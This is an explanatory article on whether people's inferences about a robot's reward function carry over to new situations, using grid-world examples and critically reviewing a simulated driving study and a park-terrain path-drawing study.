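# Do people's beliefs about a robot's objective carry over to new situations? How studies test it

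## What it means for a belief about a robot's objective to transfer

People who watch a robot at work form beliefs about what it is trying to achieve. After a few rides in a self-driving car, for example, a passenger may decide that the car puts safety ahead of speed, and so expect it to brake and fall in behind another car rather than cut in front. If that belief is accurate, it should also help the passenger predict what the car will do on unfamiliar roads. Researchers in human–robot interaction test whether such beliefs carry over by showing people some of a robot's behaviour and then asking what the robot will do in a new situation. Each piece of behaviour people see beforehand is an *example*, and each new situation in which they make a prediction is a *test item*. *Transfer* means correctly applying what was learned from the examples to a new situation.

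People can often answer a test item correctly by remembering what the robot did last time and expecting it to do the same again, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. Whether an item distinguishes learning from remembering depends on what there was to learn, and for a simple enough robot we can work this out exactly.

### The objective, and an observer who infers it

A robot that plans its own movements typically compares the trajectories open to it (a *trajectory* is the sequence of states it passes through in one situation) and takes the one that scores highest. The rule that does the scoring is its *objective*, or reward function. Engineers often write it as a weighted sum:

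R = θ · φ

φ is a list of *features*, the things the objective takes into account, such as how close a car comes to other cars or how hard it accelerates. θ is a list of *weights*, one per feature, which set how much each feature matters. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify by hand how the aims trade off. The form is less restrictive than it looks because, as Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, a feature can be as complicated as one likes.

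Take a robot that crosses a map of square tiles to reach a target. Its objective has two features, the number of grass tiles it enters and the number of rock tiles. Grass costs 1 per tile and rock costs r, so the weights are −1 and −r, and the best trajectory is simply the cheapest route. A person watching the robot knows that grass costs 1 and that r is 2, 5 or 10, but has no idea which, and gives each value a probability of one third. Those starting probabilities are the observer's *prior*. (Fixing the price of grass loses nothing. Doubling both costs would leave every route the robot takes unchanged.)

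Now the observer sees one example, in which a single rock lies on the straight line to the target. The robot walks around the rock, crossing three grass tiles instead of one rock tile. This detour is worthwhile only if r is greater than 3. A robot with r = 2 would have walked straight over the rock, so the observer can rule out 2 but not 5 or 10.

Bayes' rule gives the general form of this step. Writing ξ for the observed trajectory,

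P(θ | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ) · P(θ)

The new probability of a set of weights θ is proportional to its old probability times the probability that a robot with those weights would have taken this route. For an observer who reasons perfectly, the probability of the route is 1 if it is the best one under θ and 0 if it is not. The three values of r each start with a probability of one third and end with probabilities of 0, one half and one half. Another example would multiply in another factor. An example does not change the belief about r if the robot would take the same route for every value of r, as it would when crossing an unbroken meadow. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car alone on a highway, which keeps its lane and drives at the speed limit however it trades efficiency against distance from other cars.

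Real observers are unlikely to be this exact. With r = 2, the detour loses 3 units of reward and the direct step loses 2, and a person could easily miss a difference of one tile. One of the softer models that Huang and colleagues propose replaces the 1-or-0 factor with e^(−λd), where d is the reward the observed route gives up against the best route under θ, and λ sets how sensitive the observer is to that loss. With λ = 1, the belief moves in the same direction but less far. After the example, r = 2 keeps a probability of about 16 per cent, and 5 and 10 get about 42 per cent each.

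*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring the objective behind behaviour, expressed as a reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine already has a reward function and searches for a good *policy*, the rule for which action to take in each state. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The version that keeps a probability for every candidate reward function goes back to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, according to *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

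Much of this work has a machine watching a person, but studies of human observers treat the person as the one making inferences about the machine. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues that robots have to plan for these inferences, because what a robot does affects whether people infer the right thing about it. Later work still assumes that the observer makes inferences. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) describes a line of work that picks examples of an agent's behaviour for a model student, typically an inverse reinforcement learner.

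For Huang and colleagues, an implicit, qualitative understanding of the robot's trade-offs counts as a belief about θ, and no mental arithmetic is needed. For example, a person holds such a belief if they think the robot avoids rock but will cross it when the alternative is bad enough.

### Why a belief about the weights reaches further than a memory

A person who has a belief about r can predict the robot's route on a map they have never seen. They count the grass and rock tiles on each possible route, use r to score the routes, and expect the robot to take the one with the best score. This procedure doesn't depend on the map in the example, but it works only if the same features still matter and the robot still chooses the best route.

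*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. If it learns only to turn right at a certain intersection because the expert did, it won't know what to do at intersections the expert never visited. But if it works out that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in none of the examples. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument using drivers filmed on a closed test track and a car that must then handle city streets. Imitation can do well on the track, but a new environment requires the reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and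 transferable definition of the task".

In general, many different objectives can explain the same behaviour, just as two values of r both fit what the grass-and-rock robot did. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that if the reward behind a policy is not unique, it is unclear whether a reward learned in one environment will produce the right behaviour in another. The same problem applies to people's beliefs about robots. A belief about θ yields a prediction in every situation, but in some situations the prediction will be that the robot could do either thing.

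People can also predict what a robot will do without any belief about its objective. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways people might extend a few examples to new situations. In *objective inference*, a person works out what the robot values and then plans as the robot would. The paper models this with inverse reinforcement learning. In *case matching*, a person expects the robot to do what it did in the most similar example, with no notion of reward or goal. The paper models this with imitation learning, which maps situations directly to actions.

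Case matching can be a reasonable strategy. Lage and colleagues connect it to a long-standing theory in psychology that people classify a new object by its similarity to objects they remember. *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations* (Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf, 2024) compares the two strategies to two ways of learning a family recipe for tomato soup. Copying every step will produce good soup, but a cook who knows what each step is for can still make it when the ingredients differ a little.

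### Three test items

Suppose two people have watched the robot go around its one rock. One infers the robot's objective perfectly, and the other copies what the robot did. An experimenter has three candidate test items for telling the two people apart.

| Situation | If rock costs 2 | If rock costs 5 | If rock costs 10 | The copier expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: one rock, 2 extra tiles to avoid it | crosses | goes round | goes round | (has seen it go round) |
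| (a) One rock, 6 extra tiles | crosses | crosses | goes round | goes round |
| (b) Two rocks in a row, 2 extra tiles | either (equal cost) | goes round | goes round | goes round |
| (c) One rock, 10 extra tiles | crosses | crosses | crosses | goes round |

In item (a), a wall beside the rock makes the way round 6 tiles longer than the way across. The robot would swap one rock tile for seven grass tiles, so it goes round only if r is greater than 7. The example leaves two possible values of r. With r = 10 the robot goes round, and with r = 5 it crosses, so even the perfect learner has to guess. Scoring people on this item can give perverse results. If r is 10, the copier is right every time and the perfect learner only half the time.

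An experimenter who asks for probabilities instead of a choice could still learn something from this item, since the perfect learner should answer fifty-fifty and the copier has no reason to be unsure. The item would also make an excellent second example, because seeing what the robot does in situation (a) would determine r. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method in which a learning machine finds the states where its remaining candidate rewards leave the expert's action most uncertain, and asks for a demonstration there.

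Item (b) has the opposite defect. Two rocks lie one behind the other, and a single sidestep clears both while adding 2 tiles to the path. The robot would swap two rock tiles for four grass tiles, which is worthwhile whenever r is greater than 2. Both remaining values of r are above 2, so the perfect learner knows the robot will go around. The copier gives the same answer, having seen the robot go around a rock before. Everyone answers correctly, so the experimenter cannot tell who learned anything. An experimenter who picks test situations because they look like the examples will collect many items like this.

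Item (c) lengthens the way round to 10 extra tiles. The robot must now choose between one rock tile and eleven grass tiles, so it would detour only if r were greater than 11. Since r is either 5 or 10, the perfect learner predicts with certainty that the robot will walk over the rock, while the copier predicts that it will go round. An item like this, on which objective inference and case matching lead to different answers, is called a *diagnostic item*. Of the three items, only (c) both separates the learner from the copier and has an answer that a person can work out from the evidence. A study whose items all resemble (a) will understate what people learned, and one whose items all resemble (b) cannot distinguish learning from memory, even if scores are high.

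What the copier expects in (c) depends on what counts as similar. A copier who notices how long the detour is may decide that the example doesn't apply, and guess. So an experimenter has to define similarity to call an item diagnostic. Ibs and colleagues define it in their imitation model, which compares tiles by their own appearance and that of the four tiles around them. By that definition, the tile just before the rock can look the same in the example and in (c), with rock ahead and grass on the other sides, and the model cannot take into account that the detour is five times as long in (c).

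### Changed, correct, transferable

After a person has watched the robot, a study can test whether their belief about its objective changed, whether the belief is correct, and whether it transfers. These are separate questions, though easy to confuse, and almost any combination of answers is possible.

Suppose r is actually 10. The perfect learner's belief has changed from a probability of one third on each value to one half on 5 and one half on 10, exactly as the evidence warrants. It is not yet correct, because half the probability is still on the wrong value. Someone else might jump to the conclusion that r is 5. That belief has also changed, and it is false, but it gives the right predictions in (b) and (c) and fails only in (a). So a false belief can transfer to every situation that an experimenter happens to test.

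A correct belief can also fail to transfer. A person who is told that rock costs 10 may still expect a detour in (c) because they never compare 10 with 11. They know the objective but make a planning error. Another person may overgeneralize from one example and decide that the robot never steps on rock. The observer in the example could not conclude this, having started with only three possible values, but participants in real experiments may bring their own priors. This person inferred an objective and applied it consistently, yet they give the same wrong answer in (c) as the copier. A wrong answer on a diagnostic item therefore does not prove that someone was copying.

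A right answer on (c) also doesn't prove that the person learned anything from the example. As the table shows, a robot with r = 2 crosses the rock too, so all three of the original values give the same answer. A person who knew the possible costs but had never seen the robot move would get (c) right. A right answer does show that the person reasoned from costs instead of copying.

To detect the change in belief, an experimenter needs to ask a question both before and after the example, and its answer must have depended on the value that the example ruled out. For example, they could ask whether the robot will go two tiles out of its way to avoid a single rock elsewhere on the map. The observer should give this a probability of two thirds before the example and be certain of it afterwards. But the copier will be certain as well. In this small world, no single choice between crossing and going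 round can show both that the belief changed and that it is about the objective, because a higher penalty for rock only makes going round more attractive. If the robot crosses when the penalty is 5, it also crosses when the penalty is 2. The experimenter therefore needs the before-and-after question to show that the belief changed, and an item like (c) to show that it is about the objective.

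## The driving study: picking the car's trajectory out of four

In 2017 Huang and colleagues tested whether people could recognize how a simulated self-driving car would behave in new situations. Participants watched examples of the car's driving, then picked its trajectory out of four candidates in each of six situations they hadn't seen. The researchers' main aim was to find a good way to teach people the car's objective. A passenger can learn it slowly from whatever happens on the road, but a few well-chosen examples might teach it faster. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the examples by how well participants did on the test.

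### The car and its objective

The car always starts in the middle lane of a three-lane highway at the same speed, and its goal is either to merge into the right lane or to keep driving forward. One other car is on the highway. It starts in one of the 3 lanes, at one of 16 distances ahead or behind, and at one of 13 speeds. It then either holds its speed or changes it in one of 16 ways (17 options). With the two goals, this gives 2 × 3 × 16 × 13 × 17 = 21,216 situations, or *environments*.

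Most of the environments reveal little about the car. In 14,144 of them, the car reaches its goal without having to deal with the other car, according to *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the driving study. The remaining third fall into three classes. In each class, the car has two basic manoeuvres available, which Huang and colleagues call *strategies*.

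| Class | Environments | The two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Merging (the other car is in the right lane, where the car wants to go) | 3,536 | speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking (the other car is ahead in the same lane) | 1,768 | stay behind it, or change lanes and pass |
| Tailgating (the other car is behind in the same lane) | 1,768 | change lanes, or speed up to keep a safe distance |

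The car's objective has five features: closeness to the other car, squared acceleration, squared deviation from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The true weights, in that order, are

θ* = (−64, −0.1, −1, −0.1, −0.5)

The asterisk marks these as the weights the car actually uses. The size of the −64 can't be compared directly with the other four weights, because Huang and colleagues rescaled only those four features to run from 0 to 1. They describe the resulting car as not overly cautious about staying away from others.

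Every participant watched a car with the same objective, θ*, so someone whose own idea of normal driving happened to fit it could have done well without learning anything from the examples. Teaching a second group a different objective would have shown whether this happened.

### Observers who make mistakes

Choosing good examples requires a model of the person who will watch them. The simplest model is the exact observer from the rock example, who rules out any weights θ under which some other trajectory would have scored higher. People can't judge a trajectory that finely by eye, so Huang and colleagues also modelled approximate observers. These observers judge each θ by a distance d between the trajectory they saw, ξ, and the best trajectory under θ, ξ_θ.

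In the *deterministic* models, the observer keeps θ if the distance is within some tolerance τ and otherwise rules it out:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 if d > τ

The *probabilistic* models use the softer factor from the rock example, e^(−λd), which never rules out any θ completely.

Huang and colleagues combined each of these with three ways of measuring the distance.

| Distance | Definition of d | What the observer has trouble telling apart |
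|---|---|---|
| Reward | θ · φ(ξ_θ) − θ · φ(ξ) | trajectories that score almost the same under θ |
| Euclidean | the gap between the car's positions in ξ and ξ_θ, averaged over all time steps | trajectories that look almost the same |
| Strategy | 0 if ξ and ξ_θ follow the same strategy, ∞ if they don't | any two trajectories that follow the same strategy |

Suppose the car has cut in close in front of another car. The observer considers a slightly more cautious objective, under which the car would also have merged in front but left a little more room. The exact observer rejects this objective at once. A deterministic observer who uses the Euclidean distance keeps it if the two paths are close enough. An observer who uses the strategy distance keeps it no matter how much room the cautious car would have left.

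Two effects and three distances make six combinations but only five distinct models, because the strategy distance is always either 0 or ∞, so the deterministic and probabilistic effects give the same result. The exact observer is the deterministic model with the reward distance and τ = 0.

Huang and colleagues chose the values of τ and λ without data about people. They reasoned that people should be teachable but should need more than one or two examples. So they tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and, for each model, kept the value that led to the most examples, provided the examples after the first raised the probability of θ* by at least 0.1. A wrong guess can make the teaching fail, as in Huang's simulations, where observers twice as reluctant to rule out objectives as the teaching model assumed learned almost nothing from any set of examples.

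### Choosing the examples

The teaching algorithm starts with 1,000 candidate sets of weights, all equally likely. For every environment, it computes what the car would do under θ* and how the model observer would update after seeing that behavior. It picks the environment that would lead the observer to assign the highest probability to θ*, then repeats the search for the next example. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example helps.

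With a deterministic observer, raising the probability of θ* means ruling out wrong candidates. If 50 candidates survive the first example, each has a probability of 1/50, and the best second example is the one that removes the most of them. An example rules out the same candidates whenever it appears, but earlier examples may have already removed some of them, so showing it later never removes more new ones. Because of these diminishing returns, picking the best example at each step does nearly as well as searching for the best whole set.

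For the exact observer, the algorithm chose a single example: an environment in which every other candidate leads to a trajectory at least slightly different from the car's, so one viewing identifies θ* with certainty. This shows how unrealistic the exact model is as a description of a passenger. For the approximate models, it chose longer sequences, of up to eight examples.

Before recruiting participants, Huang and colleagues tested each sequence on simulated observers. The exact observer learned θ* perfectly from every sequence, including a random selection of environments. The approximate observers learned very little from the random selection. Sequences built on the Euclidean distance worked best across the different kinds of observer.

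### Six test items and a confidence score

Huang and colleagues tested whether participants could recognize the car's trajectory among four options. They did not ask participants for θ, because people cannot be expected to write down a list of weights. They also decided against asking participants to drive the way the car would, because it is harder for people to drive like someone else than like themselves.

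The test had two environments from each of the merging, braking and tailgating classes, one for each strategy. For example, the car's true trajectory merges in front in one merging environment and behind in the other. For each environment, participants saw four trajectories, two per strategy. They picked the one that best matched the car's driving style and rated how closely each matched it from 1 to 7. To keep the options from looking too similar, Huang and colleagues used only wrong answers whose reward under θ* fell below a threshold.

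This format makes planning errors less of a problem. A person who understands the car's trade-offs but couldn't work out its path on their own still has a good chance of recognizing it among four options. But a person can also pick the right path by elimination or luck.

Each answer earned the participant's confidence in the chosen trajectory if it was right and minus that confidence if it was wrong. The idea is that a person who is wrong had better not be sure of it. For someone who is right with probability p and always reports confidence c, the expected score per item is

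c · p − c · (1 − p) = c(2p − 1)

An average score of zero therefore corresponds to being right half the time, which is better than guessing. A person who picks at random among four trajectories has p = 1/4 and averages −c/2, or −2 at a confidence of 4.

The score also combines accuracy with confidence. Someone who gets four items right and two wrong, with confidence 7 on each, averages 2.3, while someone who gets five right and one wrong, with confidence 3 on each, averages 2.0. One group may therefore outscore another because its members recognized more trajectories or because they were surer of the ones they recognized.

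The number of right answers is easier to interpret. If a participant has probability p of getting each of the six items right, the chance of exactly k right answers is C(6, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(6−k), where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of six. This gives the following benchmarks.

| Participant | Right answers expected | Chance of four or more right | Expected score per item |
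|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all four trajectories | 1.5 | 3.8% | −c/2 |
| Knows which strategy the car will take, guesses within it | 3 | 34% | 0 |
| Has seen one strategy per class, always expects that one, guesses within it | 1.5 | 0% | −c/2 |
| Knows the trajectory | 6 | 100% | c |

Four right answers out of six are good evidence that a person was not guessing blindly, but someone who knows only the strategy would get at least four right a third of the time and at least five right 11 per cent of the time. Only a perfect six, which such a person would get 1.6 per cent of the time, would be convincing evidence that an individual could also tell the car's version of a manoeuvre from the alternative.

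Groups can provide stronger evidence. Thirty people who knew only the strategies would average 3 right answers, and if their guesses were independent, an average above about 3.4 would be unlikely to occur by chance. But Huang and colleagues compare their groups by confidence score and don't report how many answers were right, so readers can't apply this check.

Knowing the strategy still helps. To predict when the car will merge in front and when it will merge behind, a person needs either some understanding of how it trades speed against distance or many similar cases to draw on.

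### Which examples taught people best

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw the examples chosen for one observer model, either the exact one or one of the five approximate ones. At the end they had to name the car's two possible goals. Huang and colleagues excluded the 30 people who got this wrong, which left 161.

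Among the approximate models, the Euclidean distance did best and the reward distance worst, but the differences were not statistically significant (F(2,163) = 2.69, p = .07). The 163 error degrees of freedom should be fewer than the number of people analysed, yet only 161 people remained across all six groups. Counting the strategy group twice, once under each effect, could explain the discrepancy. Whether the observer was deterministic or probabilistic made no detectable difference.

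The best single model was the deterministic one that used Euclidean distance. People who saw its examples scored significantly higher than people who saw the one example chosen for the exact observer (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues take this as support for their central hypothesis, that allowing for people's imperfect inferences helps. But they picked this model as the best of five after seeing the scores, and the best of five will often look good by luck. A standard, though strict, correction is to multiply the p-value by five, which gives about 0.13. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one.

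Seeing more examples did not by itself improve scores. The correlation between the number of examples a group saw and its average score on a test item was 0.03.

Huang and colleagues ran a follow-up to test whether chosen examples work better than random ones. Another 33 people, 28 of whom passed the attention check, saw the car in eight random environments. To make the comparison fair, the researchers drew 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much they would teach an exact observer, and used the median one. Since two thirds of all environments involve no interaction, a typical sequence of eight has fewer than three examples in which the other car matters. The best model's examples still did not clearly work better than the random ones (p = 0.23), and the single example for the exact observer seemed to work worse.

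### Worse off after seeing one strategy

Looking for an explanation, Huang and colleagues noticed that people did well on test items whose strategy had appeared in their examples. People did worse when they had seen only the opposite strategy than when they had seen neither. Those who had seen the car merge only in front tended to expect it to merge in front every time.

To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the "helpful" examples for each test item. If a participant had seen the item's strategy x times, the count was x. If they had never seen it but had seen the opposite strategy y times, the count was −y. If they had seen neither, it was 0. This count correlated with the confidence score at r = 0.83, compared with 0.03 for the plain number of examples.

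Each data point behind the 0.83 correlation is a group's average on one test item. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the correlation for single participants would be lower. Huang and colleagues also devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data they used to calculate the correlation. But the general idea was older, as Huang, Held and colleagues had already argued in the abstract of a workshop paper, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, that examples should achieve coverage as well as allow for noisy inference.

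Case matching predicts this kind of harm. In the merging item where the car goes behind, a case matcher who has only seen it merge in front picks one of the two in-front trajectories and is certain to be wrong, while someone who has seen no merging guesses right a quarter of the time. For an exact observer, no example can lower the probability of θ*, because the car's behaviour never rules out the weights it actually uses. An exact observer could still get worse at a particular item if the example ruled out false objectives that happened to give the right answer there. It would be odd for this to happen with every pair of strategies, yet Huang and colleagues report the drop for each one.

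People may still have formed a belief about the objective despite the drop. Like the person who decides that the robot never steps on rock, a participant who sees the car cut in may infer too extreme an objective and expect it to cut in every time. The confidence score can also drop without people giving fewer right answers. If people are right a quarter of the time whatever they have seen, but one example raises their confidence from 2 to 5, their expected score drops from −1 to −2.5.

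Huang and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may learn the car's policy directly, or infer an objective with more features than the car's. They may also reason in two steps, first deciding which strategy the car will take and then which trajectory within it. In that case, they would need an example of each strategy.

### Adding the missing strategies

To make sure people saw both strategies, Huang and colleagues changed the algorithm. Once no further example would noticeably raise the probability of θ*, it added examples of any strategy still missing. One new group saw the examples the revised algorithm chose. Another saw one random environment for each strategy, plus one for each of the car's two goals when the other car doesn't matter. Of the 63 people recruited, 53 passed the attention check.

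The group that saw the best model's examples with the missing strategies added scored highest, and beat the original random group (p = 0.049). The group that saw random examples covering every strategy did not significantly beat the original random group (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the first result is significant only before correcting for multiple hypotheses. Correcting for just these two comparisons would double the p-value of 0.049 to about 0.10.

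They also report a marginal overall benefit of coverage, with F(1,107) = 1.82 and p = .07. These numbers don't match, since an F of 1.82 with those degrees of freedom gives a p of about .18. The 1.82 may be a t-value, which would give p = .07 and an F of about 3.3. The thesis chapter, which draws on both the 2017 paper and its 2019 journal version, repeats the figures, so it doesn't show which number is wrong.

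Even a solid benefit of coverage would not show that people had learned the objective. Someone who predicts by matching new situations to remembered ones, and who has seen both strategies in every class, always has an example of the right strategy and only has to judge which remembered situation is more like the new one. So although the merge-behind item distinguishes this kind of matching from predicting with the objective when a person has only seen the car merge in front, it may not when the person has seen both strategies.

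### Fitting both explanations to the ratings

In the abstract of the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues concede that their models "do not fully capture how humans extrapolate" and propose a stronger one. The thesis describes such a model and compares it with the alternatives, using the ratings participants had already given the four trajectories in each test item.

The inference models predict that people will find a trajectory likely if it is likely under the objectives they still believe in. Their predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.34 to 0.40. Huang's case-matching model compares the new situation only with examples from the same class. It scores a trajectory zero if the person has not seen its strategy, and otherwise scores it by its Euclidean distance from the remembered trajectories. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.40, so neither explanation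 predicted the ratings better than the other.

As printed, the case-matching formula uses distance itself as the measure of similarity, which would make the least similar trajectory the most likely. The surrounding text makes clear that the most similar trajectory should be the most likely. If 0.40 was calculated with the printed formula, it may understate how well case matching fits.

A hybrid model did better, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.61 depending on the inference model it used. It takes the lower of the two predictions, so it predicts that people will expect a trajectory only if it fits both their idea of the objective and something they have seen the car do. Huang concludes that participants relied on both kinds of learning. That is plausible, but the hybrid was built to explain a pattern in these same data, and even the highest correlation accounts for only about 37 per cent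 of the variation in the average ratings.

All the inference models in this comparison assume that people consider the same five features as the car's objective. Huang also simulated observers who ignore acceleration. Like the real participants, they learned best from the deterministic Euclidean model's examples. Huang suggests that people watching a video may have overlooked how hard the car braked, which they would have felt in a realistic driving simulator. Leaving acceleration out of the objective changes the best trajectory in half of the environments chosen as examples, and changes the strategy in 21 per cent of them. Some wrong picks could therefore come from overlooking acceleration rather than from copying.

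## The park study: rating preferences and drawing the robot's path

Participants in the driving study only had to recognize the right trajectory. Li, Scalise and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating critical points in trajectories*, had people draw the robot's whole path. The 90 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, watched a simulated robot cross a park made of grass and rock tiles. They rated how strongly the robot preferred or avoided each terrain, then drew the path they thought it would take through a park they hadn't seen. Each person did this for 16 parks. The robot's preferences changed between parks, so each drawing tested what people had learned from a single example.

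### Turns and compromises

The robot moved one tile at a time from the left side of the park to a goal on the right. In six of the parks it preferred one terrain, and each tile of that terrain cost 1 while each tile of the other cost 10. A robot that preferred grass was therefore the same as the earlier grass-and-rock robot with r = 10. Li and colleagues randomly chose three of these six parks to have a robot that preferred rock instead. In the remaining ten parks, the robot had no preference.

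Li and colleagues studied two kinds of points in a path to see which ones reveal the robot's preference. An *inflection point* is a tile where the robot changes direction. A *compromise point* is a tile that is worse than another the robot could have moved to, but is on a better route overall. For example, a robot facing a long wall of rock could step sideways onto grass, but it loses less by crossing the rock than by going around it.

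Both kinds of moment can help an exact observer narrow the range of possible values for r. The detour in the earlier example showed only that r is above 3. If the same robot also crosses a rock that it could have avoided with 12 extra tiles, r must be below 13, so an observer who has seen both knows that r is between 3 and 13.

To create an inflection point, Li and colleagues picked a tile on the robot's path and put terrain the robot avoids directly ahead of it to make the robot turn. This could leave several equally good routes (nine extra in their illustration), so they changed as few additional tiles as possible to make all but one route worse. To create a compromise point, they also put avoided terrain ahead, but extended it until going around was worse than going across. Finally, they filled in each park so that it was half grass and half rock.

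In the illustration of a compromise point, the rock runs from the top of the park to the bottom. An exact observer learns almost nothing about r from this layout, because the robot has to cross the rock however large the penalty for it is.

### What people drew

Li and colleagues scored each drawing by its *optimality ratio*:

optimality ratio = cost of the best path / cost of the drawn path

A perfect drawing scores 1. A drawing that scores 0.5 has twice the cost of the best path. The table gives the average score for the six parks where the robot had a preference, along with the other two measures, slider distance (0 to 2,000) and confidence in the drawn path (1 to 5).

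| Inflection points | Compromise points | Optimality ratio | Slider distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 1,530 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 1,860 | 3.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 1,861 | 3.34 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.51 | 1,271 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.62 | 1,544 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.72 | 1,626 | 3.57 |

Without compromise points, two inflection points raised the ratio from 0.62 to 0.81, and two more did not raise it further. The initial increase makes sense, since a robot that walks in a straight line over grass might just be heading for its goal. Four compromise points lowered the ratio at every number of inflection points, but with them, going from two to four inflection points raised the ratio from 0.62 to 0.72.

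The improvement from 0.62 to 0.81 shows that people applied something they had learned about the terrain to a new park. They couldn't have improved by copying the shape of the path they had seen, because the rocks were in different places. But a case matcher who turns whenever there is rock ahead could also have improved. This rule fails only where the robot should cross the rock, and Li and colleagues didn't choose the test parks to include such places.

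The compromise points are more informative because, by definition, a better tile was one step away from each. Someone who judges the robot tile by tile will see it choose rock over grass and conclude that it doesn't much mind rock. Only someone who compares whole routes will see that crossing the rock was better overall. The lower ratios suggest that many participants judged tile by tile.

A result from the parks without a preference fits this explanation. People drew slightly worse paths when the tile the robot turned onto and the tile it would otherwise have entered were different terrains than when they were the same (0.83 against 0.86 with four inflection points and four simulated compromises), perhaps because they mistook an arbitrary turn for a choice between grass and rock. So people may well have compared the robot's options, but only the nearest ones. But a case matcher who remembers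 only the tiles around the robot would also have trouble with compromise points, so the result doesn't show which strategy people used.

The design makes it hard to tell whether the turns and compromises caused these differences. Each combination appeared in only one park, and everyone saw the 16 parks in the same order, which Li and colleagues chose so that no three parks in a row had the same preference. If a park was confusing or came late, that would affect the average for its combination, and recruiting more people wouldn't help. Participants may also have expected any robot to prefer grass to rock. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) later avoided some of these problems in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by disguising the terrain as plain coloured shapes and varying the order of their three tasks between participants.

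Rosenthal, who co-wrote the park study, later studied how to convey a robot's route in words. In *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation* (2022), Rosenthal and colleagues found that explaining a path affects how well people predict it. But participants predicted the same path that the explanation described, so the study didn't test whether their predictions carry over to new situations.

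### Different mistakes, same ratio

A drawing contains much more information than a choice among four options. The participant has no options to take hints from and almost no chance of drawing the right path by luck. Mistakes are informative too, because a researcher can ask which objective would make the drawn path the best one. Someone who draws a straight line across all the terrain seems to think terrain doesn't matter, and someone who draws a huge detour around a thin strip of rock seems to think the robot never steps on rock.

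The optimality ratio discards most of this information. Suppose the robot's best path through a test park crosses a wall of rock once and goes around a second rock further on. It has 19 grass tiles and 1 rock tile, for a reward of −29. One participant thinks the robot has no preference and draws a straight line of 16 grass tiles and 2 rock tiles, for a reward of −36. Another thinks the robot never steps on rock and draws a path of 36 grass tiles all the way around the wall, which also has a reward of −36. Both paths have a *regret* of 7, meaning their reward is 7 lower than that of the robot's actual path. Both get a ratio of 29/36, or 0.81, although the participants have opposite beliefs about the robot.

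Drawing also leaves more room for planning errors than picking from four options. Li and colleagues had no group that was told the costs, so their results can't show how much of the gap between 0.81 and 1 comes from wrong beliefs and how much from poor route-finding. They also had no group that drew paths without seeing an example, which would have shown what people score on their prior expectations alone.

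When the robot has no preference, the ratio can hardly detect a false belief. Every tile counts equally, so the ratio is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the drawn one. If the goal is 15 tiles to the right of the start and 5 tiles up, there are C(20, 5) = 15,504 shortest paths, all of which score 1. A participant who wrongly believes that the robot prefers grass can pick the grassiest of them and still score 1. Adding 2 tiles to reach more grass only lowers the score to 20/22, or 0.91.

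As expected, average ratios in these ten parks ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. They fell as Li and colleagues added inflection points and simulated compromises (paths with a fifth of their tiles on one terrain instead of half). An average near 0.83 means that people drew paths noticeably longer than necessary, so some of them probably inferred a preference the robot didn't have. But this mistake lowers the ratio only when it lengthens the path. A score of 0.95 in one of these parks could easily reflect a worse understanding of the robot than 0.81 in a park where the penalty for crossing rock is ten times that for grass.

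### What the sliders measured

Before drawing, participants set one slider for grass and one for rock, each running from "strongly avoid" (0) to "strongly prefer" (1,000). Ratings like these could show what participants thought they had learned, which is a separate question from whether people can state an objective they are able to use.

Li and colleagues measured certainty by the distance between the two sliders, "regardless of what the robot prefers", so a person who was sure that a grass-preferring robot preferred rock would get a high value. Participants also used the sliders to show how strong they thought the preference was, so someone who was certain of a slight preference would set them close together and seem unsure. The reported scale goes up to 2,000, but two sliders that each go up to 1,000 can't be more than 1,000 apart. Li and colleagues may have added 1,000 to a difference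 that could be negative. If they subtracted the rating of the terrain the robot avoided from the rating of the one it preferred, the measure would also reflect correctness, but they don't describe it that way.

The values for robots without a preference are even harder to interpret. Scalise's 2017 thesis on the same study, *Human-Centered Design of Robot Explanations*, defines 0 as inferring no preference between the terrains. By that definition, 0 is the correct answer for these robots, and a falling value means people are getting closer to the truth. The published paper instead defines 0 as inferring the true preference with low certainty, and Li and colleagues treat falling values as a sign that people understood the robot less well. This makes sense only if they reversed the scale for these robots, so that a high value means the participant set the sliders close together, but neither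 text says they did.

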